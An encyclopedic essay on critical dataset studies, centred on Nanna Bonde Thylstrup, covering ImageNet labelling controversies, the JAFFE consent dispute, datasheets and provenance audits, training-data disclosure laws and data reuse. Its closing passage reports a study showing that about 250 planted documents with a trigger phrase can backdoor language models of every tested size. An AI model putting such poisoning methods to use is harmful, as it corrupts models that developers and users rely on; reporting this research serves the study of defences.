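# Nanna Bonde Thylstrup, critical dataset studies and the governance of AI training data

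## Thylstrup and the critical study of training datasets

Critical dataset studies is research on training datasets, the collections of texts, images or records that developers use to train machine learning models. Researchers in this area study a dataset's history, its makers and the people it affects. They ask who collected the material and on what terms, who labelled it, and what became of it later. Nanna Bonde Thylstrup, a cultural theorist at the University of Copenhagen, coined the name in 2022 for work that others had already begun.

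Thylstrup worked on libraries and archives before she turned to machine learning. Her books listed by the University of Copenhagen include *The Politics of Mass Digitization* (2019), on the large-scale digitization of cultural collections, and *Uncertain Archives* (2021), a volume of critical keywords for the age of big data. She edited the second with Daniela Agostinho, Annie Ring, Catherine D'Ignazio and Kristin Veel, according to the author note to her *Vexed Intimacies*. Her later articles deal with training data directly. *Politics of data reuse in machine learning systems*, written with Hansen and colleagues, examines what happens when organisations reuse datasets. Ratner and Thylstrup followed researchers as they negotiated which citizens' data to include in a model for public welfare. She now leads Data Loss, a project with European Research Council funding. According to the University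 of Copenhagen's *Data loss (DALOSS)* page, the project studies the disappearance, destruction and dispossession of data on the web, in public administration and on social media.

### How a dataset's makers shape a model

Machine learning engineers supply examples where conventional programmers would write rules, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) gives the case of a cat detector. If its makers train it only on pictures of cats indoors, it will have trouble recognizing a cat in a yard. If they also test it only on indoor cats, it will get a high score and nobody will notice the fault.

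The labels in a dataset matter as much as the pictures. In supervised learning, someone attaches the desired answer to each example, and training pushes the model towards reproducing that answer, whether or not it is correct. Engineers often call these answers "ground truth". In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of research on how the field makes and uses datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) prefer "target labels", because the labels need not be objective or representative of anything.

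ImageNet, the dataset behind much of modern computer vision, involved a long series of such decisions. Fei-Fei Li, then a computer scientist at Princeton, started working on it in 2007. Her team took its categories from WordNet, a hierarchical database of English words ("chair" under "seat", "seat" under "furniture") that the psychologist George Miller developed in the 1980s. They searched for the nouns on image search engines and collected the results, along with pictures from photo-sharing sites such as Flickr. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then checked whether each picture matched its word.

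By autumn 2011 the collection held 14,197,087 images in 21,841 categories (Luccioni and Crawford, *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, 2024). Li's team also ran an annual contest on a subset of 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won it with an error rate of 16%, compared with about 25% for the leading programs the year before. That result put neural networks back at the centre of AI research and increased demand for very large datasets.

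Small choices in this procedure had measurable effects. Paullada and colleagues describe an analysis of ImageNet's labelling step. Workers confirmed that an object was present somewhere in a picture, but the finished dataset allowed only one label per picture, so a picture with several things in it could be labelled as something in the background. Another group rebuilt part of ImageNet using the original instructions and images from the same period, and still got a different distribution of data, largely because of how many workers had to agree before a label counted. Luccioni and Crawford note that models with high reported accuracy on the original did worse on the rebuilt version. Even without any cultural theory, these findings show that a benchmark score partly measures labelling decisions that most users never see.

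### Crawford and Paglen's reading of the labels

Kate Crawford, a media studies scholar, and Trevor Paglen, an artist, ask a more political question about the same material. After two years of looking at hundreds of image collections, they published the essay *Excavating AI* in September 2019, in which they call their method an archaeology of datasets. They divide a training set into three layers: the overall taxonomy, the individual classes, and the single labelled image. At each layer, they ask what someone would have to believe for the arrangement to make sense.

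Crawford and Paglen concentrated on the 2,833 subcategories under "person" in ImageNet. Some were occupations and hobbies. Others were racial slurs, sexual insults or judgments of character, applied to photographs of real people taken from the web without their knowledge. A child in sunglasses was labelled a "failure, loser", and a young woman on a beach towel was labelled a "kleptomaniac". WordNet includes "kleptomaniac" because it is an English word, but ImageNet's makers set out to find pictures for WordNet's nouns, and their design assumed that kleptomaniacs can be recognised by their appearance. Crawford and Paglen compare this with physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from faces.

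They also built a demonstration, ImageNet Roulette, by training a model on the person categories alone and letting the public upload portraits. Hanna and colleagues recount that it labelled a *Guardian* journalist with an ethnic slur. Roulette is weak evidence about AI systems in use, because a model trained only on those categories can output only those labels. Crawford and Paglen also acknowledge that developers typically used ImageNet to recognise objects. The 1,000-category contest set has only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

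Better evidence came later from Luccioni and Crawford, though Crawford was already a critic of ImageNet. After the criticism, ImageNet's team reviewed the person categories, removed 1,593 as potentially offensive and 1,081 as insufficiently visual, and kept 158. Luccioni and Crawford then checked 65 models in a widely used public library of image models. Only one had used the cleaned version, although 20 dated from after its release. Another 24 used the 2011 version, and 38 used in-house versions from Google and Microsoft that derived from it. The disputed labels were therefore used to train models that people download tens of thousands of times, but a survey of dataset versions cannot show whether the labels made those models behave worse.

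Crawford and Paglen also make a stronger claim, that deleting offensive terms or balancing skin tones offers no easy fix because sorting people by appearance is already a political act. One of their examples is Diversity in Faces, a set of almost a million Flickr photographs that IBM assembled after critics showed that its software often failed on darker-skinned faces. To measure diversity, IBM's researchers added facial symmetry and skull shape to the annotations, which brought back the measurements of nineteenth-century race science. The cleaned ImageNet offers some further support for the claim, since its 158 surviving categories include "friend" and "stranger", and a photograph can't show which of the two a person is. The argument is much less persuasive for apples and chairs, which the essay's general statements also cover.

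### The dispute over JAFFE

The example Crawford and Paglen chose to explain their three layers has proved a poor one. JAFFE is a set of 213 photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen wrote that its purpose was to help machine learning systems recognise emotions. Michael Lyons, who made it in 1996 with the psychologists Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba, explains in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (Lyons, 2021) that the three instead wanted to test a mathematical model of facial appearance based on neurons in the visual cortex. Sixty Japanese women rated each picture on a five-level scale for each of six expression words. The researchers then compared how similar the pictures were in these ratings with how similar they were according to the model, and did not train a machine learning system. JAFFE was first used as a training set at the suggestion of Zhengyou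 Zhang, a computer vision researcher who had heard Lyons speak, and only afterwards became a common benchmark.

Lyons (2020) had already made a more serious complaint in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, which points out that the women in JAFFE had consented to non-commercial scientific research. Crawford and Paglen showed more than a hundred of the pictures in *Training Humans*, an exhibition at the Fondazione Prada in Milan, and used JAFFE again at a Prada event in a Paris restaurant. Visitors and photographers spread the images online. Getty Images offered for sale a photograph that clearly showed one woman's face, and she was dismayed when Lyons told her. He separates constructed datasets, whose makers photograph volunteers on known terms, from scraped ones, where consent is uncertain or unknown. He argues that Crawford and Paglen, by treating both as "training sets", lost sight of terms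 they were breaking themselves while they condemned others for using faces without permission.

The replies that Lyons reports do not answer the objection. The artists and the Fondazione Prada maintained that the exhibition counted as non-commercial scientific research. Crawford said in an interview that visitors who recognised a face could have it removed, but this is no substitute for asking permission first. According to Lyons (2021) in *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist*, which gives one side of a bitter quarrel, Paglen accused Lyons on Twitter in September 2021 of harassment and of trying to shut down his publications. The editor-in-chief of *AI & Society*, which had published the essay that summer, removed a figure because of copyright and consent concerns, as Crawford and Paglen (2021) report in *Correction to: Excavating AI*. The sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose was also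 removed.

Lyons seems right on both counts, but his own data support the broader argument he is attacking. Raters gave "fear" the highest score for only 25% of the fear poses. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans classified one of the anger poses as anger. Lyons and his colleagues knew that the labels were loose. In a file distributed with the pictures, they warned that expressions are always mixtures and that a label records the pose they asked for. Lyons also doubts that many engineers who later trained on JAFFE thought much about the psychology of emotion. Crawford and Paglen's list of assumptions may therefore fairly describe what some later users did with the labels, but it misrepresents what the makers believed, and nobody can distinguish the makers' beliefs from the later uses by looking only at the pictures and category names.

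### Denton and colleagues on the makers

To tell them apart, a researcher needs the papers, people and working habits behind a dataset. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) propose studying these. Most of the team worked at Google Research. The lead author appears on the paper as Emily Denton and now publishes as Remi Denton (*Remi Denton*, Google Research). The team credits Crawford and Paglen's archaeology as a large part of their motivation, but takes its method, genealogy, from the philosopher Michel Foucault. Genealogy means tracing how a practice formed historically, so that it stops looking natural or inevitable.

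Their starting point is that datasets work as infrastructure. Like plumbing, a successful dataset sinks into the background, and its users forget that somebody once chose its contents. The researchers set out four questions:

- How do dataset developers describe and justify their decisions? Here the team treats the dataset and its accompanying papers as a text, and looks for conventions both stated and unstated.
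- What are the histories of the main benchmark datasets? This calls for close study of a handful of them and interviews with the people who built and labelled them.
- How does a dataset become authoritative, and what does that do to research? Citation patterns and institutional networks are the evidence.
- What are the current routines of collecting, curating and labelling data? The researchers want to watch these in person, in the computer science centres of Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal, since much of the negotiation leaves no written record.

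The "people" in the title are mainly those who make datasets. Denton and colleagues want to shift attention from data subjects, who are already heavily studied and surveilled, to those with the power to decide on categories and the crowdworkers whose labour goes unmentioned. They also want datasets to be contestable as well as transparent, so that outsiders can challenge the choices built into them, because seeing inside a system is of little use to someone who cannot change it. The paper is a short workshop contribution and should be credited as a plan.

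The team carried out part of it for ImageNet. In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, Denton, Hanna, Amironesei, Andrew Smart and Nicole (2021) analysed the major texts about the dataset's creation and impact. They found that the assumptions around ImageNet, and around large vision datasets generally, rest on three themes: the accumulation of more and more data, the idea that computation can construct meaning, and the invisibility of certain kinds of data labour.

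Their magazine essay *Lines of Sight* gives concrete examples of the first and last. Li called Mechanical Turk a "godsend", yet the workers who did the checking rarely appear in accounts of ImageNet's success. And when critics find that a model fails for some group of people, researchers often answer that it needs more data. Hanna and colleagues object that this answer favours the companies that already hold the most data, and can justify taking more from the people the model failed. That is a good objection to collecting data without consent, but it does not show that better coverage fails to help. Denton and colleagues themselves grant that more balanced data plays "a non-trivial role" in meeting technical definitions of fairness.

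### What Thylstrup named, and what archives add

In *The Ethics and Politics of Data Sets in the Age of Machine Learning*, published in *Media, Culture & Society*, Thylstrup (2022) begins by observing that datasets are fundamental to machine learning but rarely studied critically. She sees a critical discussion emerging in recent years, which she identifies as "critical dataset studies". In her account, its participants challenge the idea that datasets are merely operational instruments. She names no individual works in the abstract, but she describes the discussion's aim with a phrase in quotation marks, to "bring people back in", which is very nearly the title of a paper by Denton and colleagues.

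Her own contribution draws on critical archival studies, which examines how archives exercise power through what they keep, describe and discard. An archivist's catalogue determines what later readers can find and under what name, much as ImageNet's categories determined which labels a model could apply to a person. In *Archives*, Thylstrup and Veel also use archival theory to discuss criminal records, which were not made for machine learning, as training data. In the 2022 article, Thylstrup uses this theory to argue that deletion and accountability, which she calls linear notions, are not enough by themselves. She argues that dataset ethics also needs an account of remains, meaning what persists of data and of the people in it after deletion, and of response-ability, a continuing duty to answer to those affected.

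This shifts the meaning of the borrowed phrase. Crawford and Paglen look at what a dataset's categories imply about the people in the pictures, while Denton and colleagues look at the people who made the dataset. Thylstrup seems to be concerned with the people who remain in a dataset after its makers have finished with it or withdrawn it. Her keywords include "consent", "deletion" and "trace". Most of the models in the ImageNet survey used categories that the official version of ImageNet no longer contains, which suggests why someone might want this third perspective.

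Fairly modest evidence suggests that her standing in this field is solid. Knowing Machines (2022), a reading list for people who study machine learning datasets, includes her article among twelve "starting points", together with *Excavating AI*, Denton and colleagues' agenda and the survey by Paullada and colleagues. The compilers chose it within about three months of its publication. In their introduction they refer to a "growing literature on ML datasets" and do not use her term for it. Velkova and Johnson, reviewing the wider field of critical data studies, cite her work from 2019, the year her book on mass digitization was published, as one of several sources on data and power.

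Her public commentary has mostly been about memory and loss. In 2023 she wrote in *The New York Times* about the fragility of the world's digital memory. She wrote there again in April 2025, with Richard Ovenden of the Bodleian Libraries, against politicians who delete inconvenient facts. None of the recent publications and press appearances that the University of Copenhagen lists for her is about AI safety or alignment.

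## Documenting datasets and tracing their origins

Most people who use a dataset never meet its makers, so they depend on its documentation, a written account of the dataset's origin, contents, intended uses and limits. The best-known form is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru, Kate Crawford and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*, a paper circulated in 2018 and published in a journal in 2021. The idea comes from electronics, where even a cheap component has a sheet listing its operating characteristics and recommended uses.

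### What a datasheet contains

The questions follow the stages of a dataset's life. Its makers state why they built it and who paid for it. They describe what each item is, how many there are, and whether anyone could identify a person from them. They explain how they collected the material, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people whose data they collected knew and consented. They then describe how they cleaned and labelled the data, which uses are suitable or unsuitable, and the terms of distribution, and they name someone who will maintain the dataset and correct errors.

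Gebru and colleagues want a dataset's makers to answer the datasheet's questions by hand, because the questions should also make them think while they can still make changes. The answers are mainly for people deciding whether to use the dataset, though the paper also mentions journalists, policymakers and the people whose data it contains. The makers write the answers and nobody has to check them, so a datasheet is a statement by an interested party. It describes one dataset at one time.

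Later guidance gives more of the work to dataset users. Ciston's *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025), edited by Mike Ananny and Crawford for the Knowing Machines project, is for engineers, journalists, artists and activists who work with datasets that somebody else made. It advises them to check licences before downloading anything, since the download alone can create legal liability. It also recommends looking for ethical problems that the makers did not list, finding out from repositories and journalism how others have used the data, and being prepared to abandon a project. The guide points readers to Knowing Machines' "Critical Dataset Studies Reading List", whose title uses Thylstrup's term.

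This is sensible advice, but Ciston also notes that many datasets are far too large to check by hand. Users still need a reliable record of provenance, meaning where the data came from, who collected it, on what terms, and who has handled it since.

### From a Flickr album to a face recognition dataset

Suppose a photographer uploads pictures of a birthday party to Flickr under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse them on stated conditions. Yahoo includes them in YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr items. Researchers at the University of Washington then use that collection to build MegaFace, a face recognition dataset. They use a face detector to discard pictures without faces, and they drop accounts with few pictures to improve the odds of having several photographs of the same person. Another team draws on MegaFace for DiveFace, which is meant to make face recognition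 work across ethnic groups.

The party is invented, but the three datasets are real. Scheuerman, Weathington, Denton and colleagues (2023) trace the links between them in *From Human to Data to Dataset*.

Even a perfect datasheet at every stage would have done little for the guests. The Creative Commons terms carried over from YFCC100M to the datasets derived from it, but the photographer had granted the licence and the guests had agreed to nothing. A guest would also have to know about all three datasets to trace her own face. After the University of Washington withdrew MegaFace in 2020, DiveFace began to take the same images directly from YFCC100M. A record that named only YFCC100M as the source would be accurate, but it would omit the stage at which somebody picked out the faces.

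Other chains break in more ordinary ways:

- **Copying.** Anyone could download 75 of the 125 datasets that Scheuerman and colleagues examined without filling in a form, so no list exists of who holds a copy.
- **Merging.** PISC, a dataset about social relationships, combines images from three earlier datasets with others from Flickr, Twitter and search engines. Each source has its own terms.
- **Relicensing.** Of 22 datasets built partly or wholly from older ones, only three discussed the parent's licence.
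- **Decay.** The makers of PubFig, a set of public figures' faces, published web links in place of pictures. Many links died, and a later team built its own dataset from whatever was left.

### How complete the records are

All 125 datasets in the same survey contain people and come from public sources, but only two of the accompanying papers mention consent. In one of those two cases, the permission came from copyright holders, who may not be the people pictured. Of the 109 datasets scraped from the web, 73 came with no mention of the original licences, though Scheuerman and colleagues note that this omission does not prove a breach. They chose 37 of the datasets for reasons such as heavy citation or earlier criticism and drew the other 88 at random, so the proportions are not estimates for the whole field.

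Text datasets have similar gaps. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, audited more than 1,800 of them and compared the licences shown on popular hosting sites with the terms it could establish itself. The sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and over half of the listings had errors. In 2024 the group extended the work to nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets carried a restrictive licence, yet over 80% of the source content came with non-commercial restrictions. An audit can't settle whether those restrictions legally bind later users, but the figures suggest that someone who reads only a dataset's own licence will often miss terms attached to its sources.

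These audits cover datasets that outsiders can inspect. Commercial developers mostly keep theirs private, so researchers measure what the companies disclose instead. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern data. These include whether a company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data, the name of its web crawler and how sites can opt out, and the pay and location of its data workers. The average overall score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

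Part of the fall may come from stricter scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's results page, says that the team rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. But some companies did become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and lists training data among four topics on which the entire industry is opaque. The index measures willingness to disclose, so a company could earn full marks for describing a dataset that critics would find appalling.

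Companies often call a model "open" when anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produces, even if they disclose little about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. But fuller release is possible. In the same report, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code.

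### When the record is accurate and still a problem

Better records would fix many of these faults, but not a difficulty raised in archival theory. In their chapter on criminology, Thylstrup and Veel apply that theory to police files, which they treat as evidence about policing as much as about crime.

Their starkest example is a Missouri court case of 1855, which they take from the scholar Saidiya Hartman. The record shows that the owner of an enslaved woman, Celia, raped her repeatedly from the time he bought her, and that she eventually killed him. It treats only the killing as a crime. Even if an archivist established which court produced the file and who had kept it since, the file would still present Celia as the offender.

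Thylstrup and Veel then discuss face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a programme that tests companies' systems. Researchers led by Os Keyes showed in 2019 that the test images included pictures of exploited children, visa applicants (especially from Mexico), and people who had been arrested and had since died. Other pictures showed travellers boarding aircraft and people booked on suspicion of a crime. The anthropologist Nina Toft Djanegara has written about the booking photographs of migrants detained near the Mexican border. Officials took these photographs, and engineers later used them for a different purpose without the migrants' knowledge.

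The chapter does not put this in terms of provenance, but the point applies directly. The datasheet entry "Source: police booking photographs" can be true without explaining why officers stopped these people and not others, or whether the people booked were later convicted. How much this matters depends on the task. A model trained to predict offending from arrest records learns to reproduce the institution's judgment. In NIST's tests, the label is only the person's identity, which is correct even if the arrest was unjust. The main objections there are the lack of consent and the selection of people whose faces the government had available. The chapter's heading for the case, "Criminal records as training data", also blurs the distinction between training and testing, since NIST used the pictures to test systems that others had trained.

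Rolan and Lewis (2024) argue in *The perpetual twilight of records* that the people in an archival record are participants in it, and that institutions should seek their consent before each new kind of use. Consent should be free, informed, specific to a purpose and open to withdrawal, and inattention should not count as agreement. They work at an Australian laboratory that develops technology against child exploitation, and they argue that such technology should not itself depend on exploitative data. They have built a collection system on these principles. This approach seems workable for a dataset whose contributors are known and reachable. It is hard to see how anyone would start seeking consent for billions of scraped pages, though Rolan and Lewis would probably reply that this counts against scraping.

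### Tracing an output back to the data

Dataset documentation follows data from collection to use, whereas *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) works back from a model's answer to its training data. The tool comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the full training data of its OLMo language models. It searches that data for passages that match parts of the answer word for word, giving priority to long matches made of unusual words. It then retrieves the documents that contain these matches and ranks them by how closely they relate to the conversation. The largest model's training data contain about 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the search takes seconds because the institute has indexed the text in advance.

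A match shows that the model's training data contained that exact string. This is useful for checking whether a striking phrase was copied, or for finding the page behind a false statement. It does not show that the page caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results causally. A common sentence may occur in thousands of documents, and removing the one displayed might not change the answer. The model might also have produced the same words from general patterns without that document. A text that influenced the answer in paraphrase would not appear in the results. To establish a cause, researchers would need to retrain the model without the passage and compare the answers, or estimate the effect of doing so.

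The tool also works only where a developer has made the training data available, which rules out nearly all the companies in the transparency index. A matching document is only part of a provenance record, since it doesn't show whether the writer agreed to this use. Thylstrup and her co-authors also have wider doubts about relying on traceability.

### What the law requires developers to publish

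Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Providers must name their large public datasets, say whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data, and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by volume. Small firms have a lighter rule for listing domains. Providers also describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

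The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The Act lets the Commission enforce it from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By late 2025, signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models had made little visible difference to data disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they said more about matters such as usage policies.

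Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as some used in recruitment or policing. Providers must examine their data for bias and gaps and account for its origin. For personal data, they must also account for the original purpose of collection, which is close to the concern Thylstrup and Veel raise about booking photographs. The Act's annex on technical documentation uses the word "datasheets", but these documents are for regulators, and the public has no general right to read them. Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk duties apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027 and in others until August 2028.

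California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics on which developers must post a high-level summary. The topics include the datasets' sources or owners, the number and kinds of data points, when the data were collected, any cleaning, and whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material. The statute has no penalty of its own. According to a legislative analysis, the state was expected to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

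xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot and one of the two lowest scorers in the transparency index, has sued to stop the state from enforcing the law against it. It argues that the summaries are compelled speech, that the statute is vague, and that disclosure would hand its trade secrets to rivals. A federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later. The duty remains in force meanwhile. The Knight First Amendment Institute supports the state, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that such laws can break up companies' "information monopolies" over how their systems work.

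Developers have published little detail so far. OpenAI's summary, as Popular AI describes it, covers its systems together and divides the data broadly into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary also names broad groups. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings may find a dataset name and a period to investigate, but neither company has to provide a searchable list of works.

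Set against the questions that dataset scholars ask, the public disclosures cover origin in outline and very little about people.

| Question | Datasheet | EU public summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Yes, for each dataset | Large datasets and most-scraped domains | Sources or owners, in outline |
| On what terms? | Yes | Partly: licensing and copyright opt-outs | Partly: purchase, licensing and copyright status |
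| Who labelled it, and for what pay? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the people in it consent? | Yes | No | No, only whether personal information is present |
| Can one person find their own item? | Rarely | No | No |

AB 412, a stricter bill that was before California's legislature in June 2026, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the necessary information often does not exist and that nobody could realistically obtain it. The provenance audits largely support this objection for existing collections. It is weaker for data that developers have yet to collect, because they can still record where each item came from.

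## Reusing data and judging its quality

Companies keep the search logs, clicks and location records that people produce online, and often find new uses for them. In *Data Out of Place* (2019), Thylstrup calls these records digital traces and proposes that researchers think of them as waste.

Scholars had mostly discussed data traces as a privacy problem, asking who can see them and what they reveal about a person. Treating traces as waste also raises questions about disposal and recycling. If a company strips the names from old search logs and trains a model on them, that may settle the privacy complaint, but the company still profits from material its users thought they had left behind. Thylstrup also links the data economy to abuse and environmental pollution, which she argues follow gendered and colonial patterns of violence. But online abuse and polluted land have different causes and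 remedies, and calling both "toxic" does not by itself connect them.

Her title plays on "matter out of place", a definition of dirt associated with the anthropologist Mary Douglas. Discard Studies' *No insides on the outsides* (2019) explains that Douglas saw dirt as a consequence of ordering, because any system of sorting has to reject what does not fit. Discard Studies' *Waste is not "matter out of place"* (2019) gives the example of hair, which people admire on a head but object to in soup. Its title warns against stretching the phrase too far, since mercury in a river poisons fish regardless of how people classify it.

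On this view, whether data is "clean" or "toxic" depends partly on who is sorting it and for what purpose. Thylstrup (2024), in *The Entanglements, Experiments, and Uncertainties of Algorithmic Regimes*, gives the example of software that detects toxic comments, which often fails because language changes and because speech that is taboo in one community is ordinary in another. She also cites Catherine D'Ignazio on outliers. An unusual value may be a recording error, or it may represent a real person who differs from the majority, so an analyst who deletes it may be removing that person from the data. Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie, in *Health and toxicity in content moderation*, argue that the toxicity metaphor often serves to sidestep the hardest problems of democratic governance.

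### What counts as good training text

Developers of language models usually start from Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages, and discard most of it as low quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested five standard filters on a sample of about 670 million tokens. One filter kept only pages that a classifier scored as English, which left 28.2% of the sample. Another looked for common English words such as "the" and "with". The strictest of the five kept 2.1%. A well-written page in Danish would fail the English filter, so text can count as low quality because it isn't in English.

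How useful a text was depended on the size of the model. The smallest models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them) did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions, once they had made enough passes over the data. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled at random.

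This does not mean that developers should stop filtering now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on a standard filtered version only at around 10^30 computing operations. They also judged quality mainly by how well a model predicted held-out text, mostly in English. A page can improve those predictions and still contain dangerous instructions, or photographs and stories that nobody agreed to share.

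### Reuse entanglements

In a 2022 article, Thylstrup, Kristian Bondo Hansen, Mikkel Flyverbom and Louise Amoore argue that even careful sorting is based on a mistaken view of data. They reject three assumptions they find in corporate and government plans to reuse data.

One assumption is that reuse is linear, a first use followed by a separate second one. Engineers keep building new systems from networks they have already trained, which makes use and reuse hard to separate. A second is that data comes in discrete, "raw" units that people can move about without changing them. The last is that reuse is apolitical. Here the four discuss the World Food Programme's partnership with Palantir, a software company that works for defence and police agencies. The UN programme said there was no cause for concern because Palantir would not see beneficiaries' information. The four reply that even non-personal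 data about refugees' movements raises political questions when a defence contractor handles it, including what the contractor's models might carry over into other work.

Thylstrup and colleagues draw on Karen Barad, a theorist who takes the idea of entanglement from quantum physics, for the point about discrete units. Barad argues that the boundaries between things come from the arrangement in which people observe or use them, so things do not exist separately before they interact. A police booking photograph, for instance, becomes a test of face recognition only when someone pairs it with a name, a second photograph and a piece of software. Thylstrup and colleagues conclude that data does not exist as data before its use.

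Their clearest technical example is the reuse of layers. An image-recognition network processes a picture in layers, and engineers often keep the early layers of a trained network when they adapt it to a new task. According to the article, a residue of the earlier images stays in the model and affects how it behaves in its new setting. The article also quotes a leaked document by privacy engineers at Facebook, who compared the company's user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake and asked, "How do you put that ink back in the bottle?"

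### From "hard" to "impossible"

Thylstrup and colleagues go further and say that these entanglements make it impossible to isolate data and retrace its path, but their evidence supports a weaker claim.

The Facebook engineers were describing systems their own company had built "with open borders". A company could instead log every copy and restrict where it goes, at some cost. The document is also about how user data flows through a company's systems, while the layers example is about how data influences a trained network. These problems are different because an engineer may know exactly which documents went into a model and still be unable to say how each one affected it.

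The article tries to connect them by treating training as reuse, since a network generates corrections at each pass and feeds them back into its calculations. This describes training accurately, but it stretches the term "data reuse" a long way, and anyone can still keep a list of inputs. Barad's philosophy does not settle the matter either. If things entangle whenever they interact, then a paper file also entangles with its readers, and archivists can still trace files.

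Partial tracing is possible with tools such as OLMoTrace or by retraining a model without the data in question. The article's claim is strongest for a finished model that others have copied and adapted, because separating out one record's influence is much harder in that case.

### Choosing variables for a Danish child protection model

Thylstrup's next study of reuse, *Citizens' data afterlives* (Ratner and Thylstrup, 2024), is about people who tried hard to keep data within limits. From 2021 to 2023, Ratner and Thylstrup followed RISK, a privately funded Danish research project developing a model to help social workers judge which children were at risk of maltreatment. Danish municipalities must assess each referral, such as a teacher's report of concern, within 24 hours.

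RISK trained its model on all 173,044 referrals registered nationally between April 2016 and December 2017, which concerned 90,644 children. It also used child protection records from two years before that period and one year after. The state had set up the referral archive in 2015 partly to expose municipalities that failed to act. Ratner and Thylstrup call the archive's later use for prediction an "afterlife" of the data.

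The registers do not record maltreatment, so the team needed a substitute. It chose placement outside the home within a year of the referral, because the model could predict this outcome best and because it correlated with other signs of harm. Like a model trained on arrest records, RISK's model learned to predict a decision by the authorities. If a child was abused and nobody intervened, the child appeared in the data as not placed.

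To choose the inputs, the team asked a partner municipality what its social workers looked at, and searched the registers for similar data. A junior data scientist added the parents' age at the child's birth largely on intuition. The researchers left out health and education data because they thought a tool that used them would be illegal in practice. They later used some of these records to check whether children with high scores also had more fractures, damaged teeth or mental illness. They reasoned that fractures might even be a less biased sign of abuse than placement, since they depend less on caseworkers' judgment.

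Similarly, the team kept gender and ethnicity out of the model but used them to test the scores for bias, because other variables might stand in for them. Ratner and Thylstrup note that, oddly, the fewer variables the researchers put into the model, the more data they needed to check it. They call the datasets used for these checks "shadow" afterlives.

Therese Moreau, a student outside the team, noticed while writing her bachelor's thesis that the model gave a sexually abused two-year-old a risk score of 7 and a twelve-year-old a score of 10. Older children are placed in care more often, but that does not mean younger ones are safer. The team responded by ranking children only against others of the same age, so a tenth of each age group always falls into the highest band, regardless of how risk is actually distributed.

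The case partly supports the 2022 argument and partly counts against it. RISK's researchers could say which registers they used, and they kept health records out of training. But leaving out a variable did not guarantee that they had left out the information in it, so they went back to check for ethnic bias.

One project cannot show how often any of this happens. The account relies heavily on interviews with the people who built the model, and Ratner and Thylstrup themselves contrast Danish public research with large technology companies' demand for data. The case shows in detail how legal caution, intuition and a critical magazine article can all shape a dataset. The researchers abandoned their plan to test the model on real cases when its legality became uncertain, so the case cannot show whether the choices would have helped children.

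### Small and hidden traces

AI safety researchers have tested versions of the claim that a residue of old data can matter in a new system. Their main results date from 2025 and 2026, after the Thylstrup articles described above, so the comparison that follows is not hers.

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that a model learns unwanted behaviour. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every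 model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

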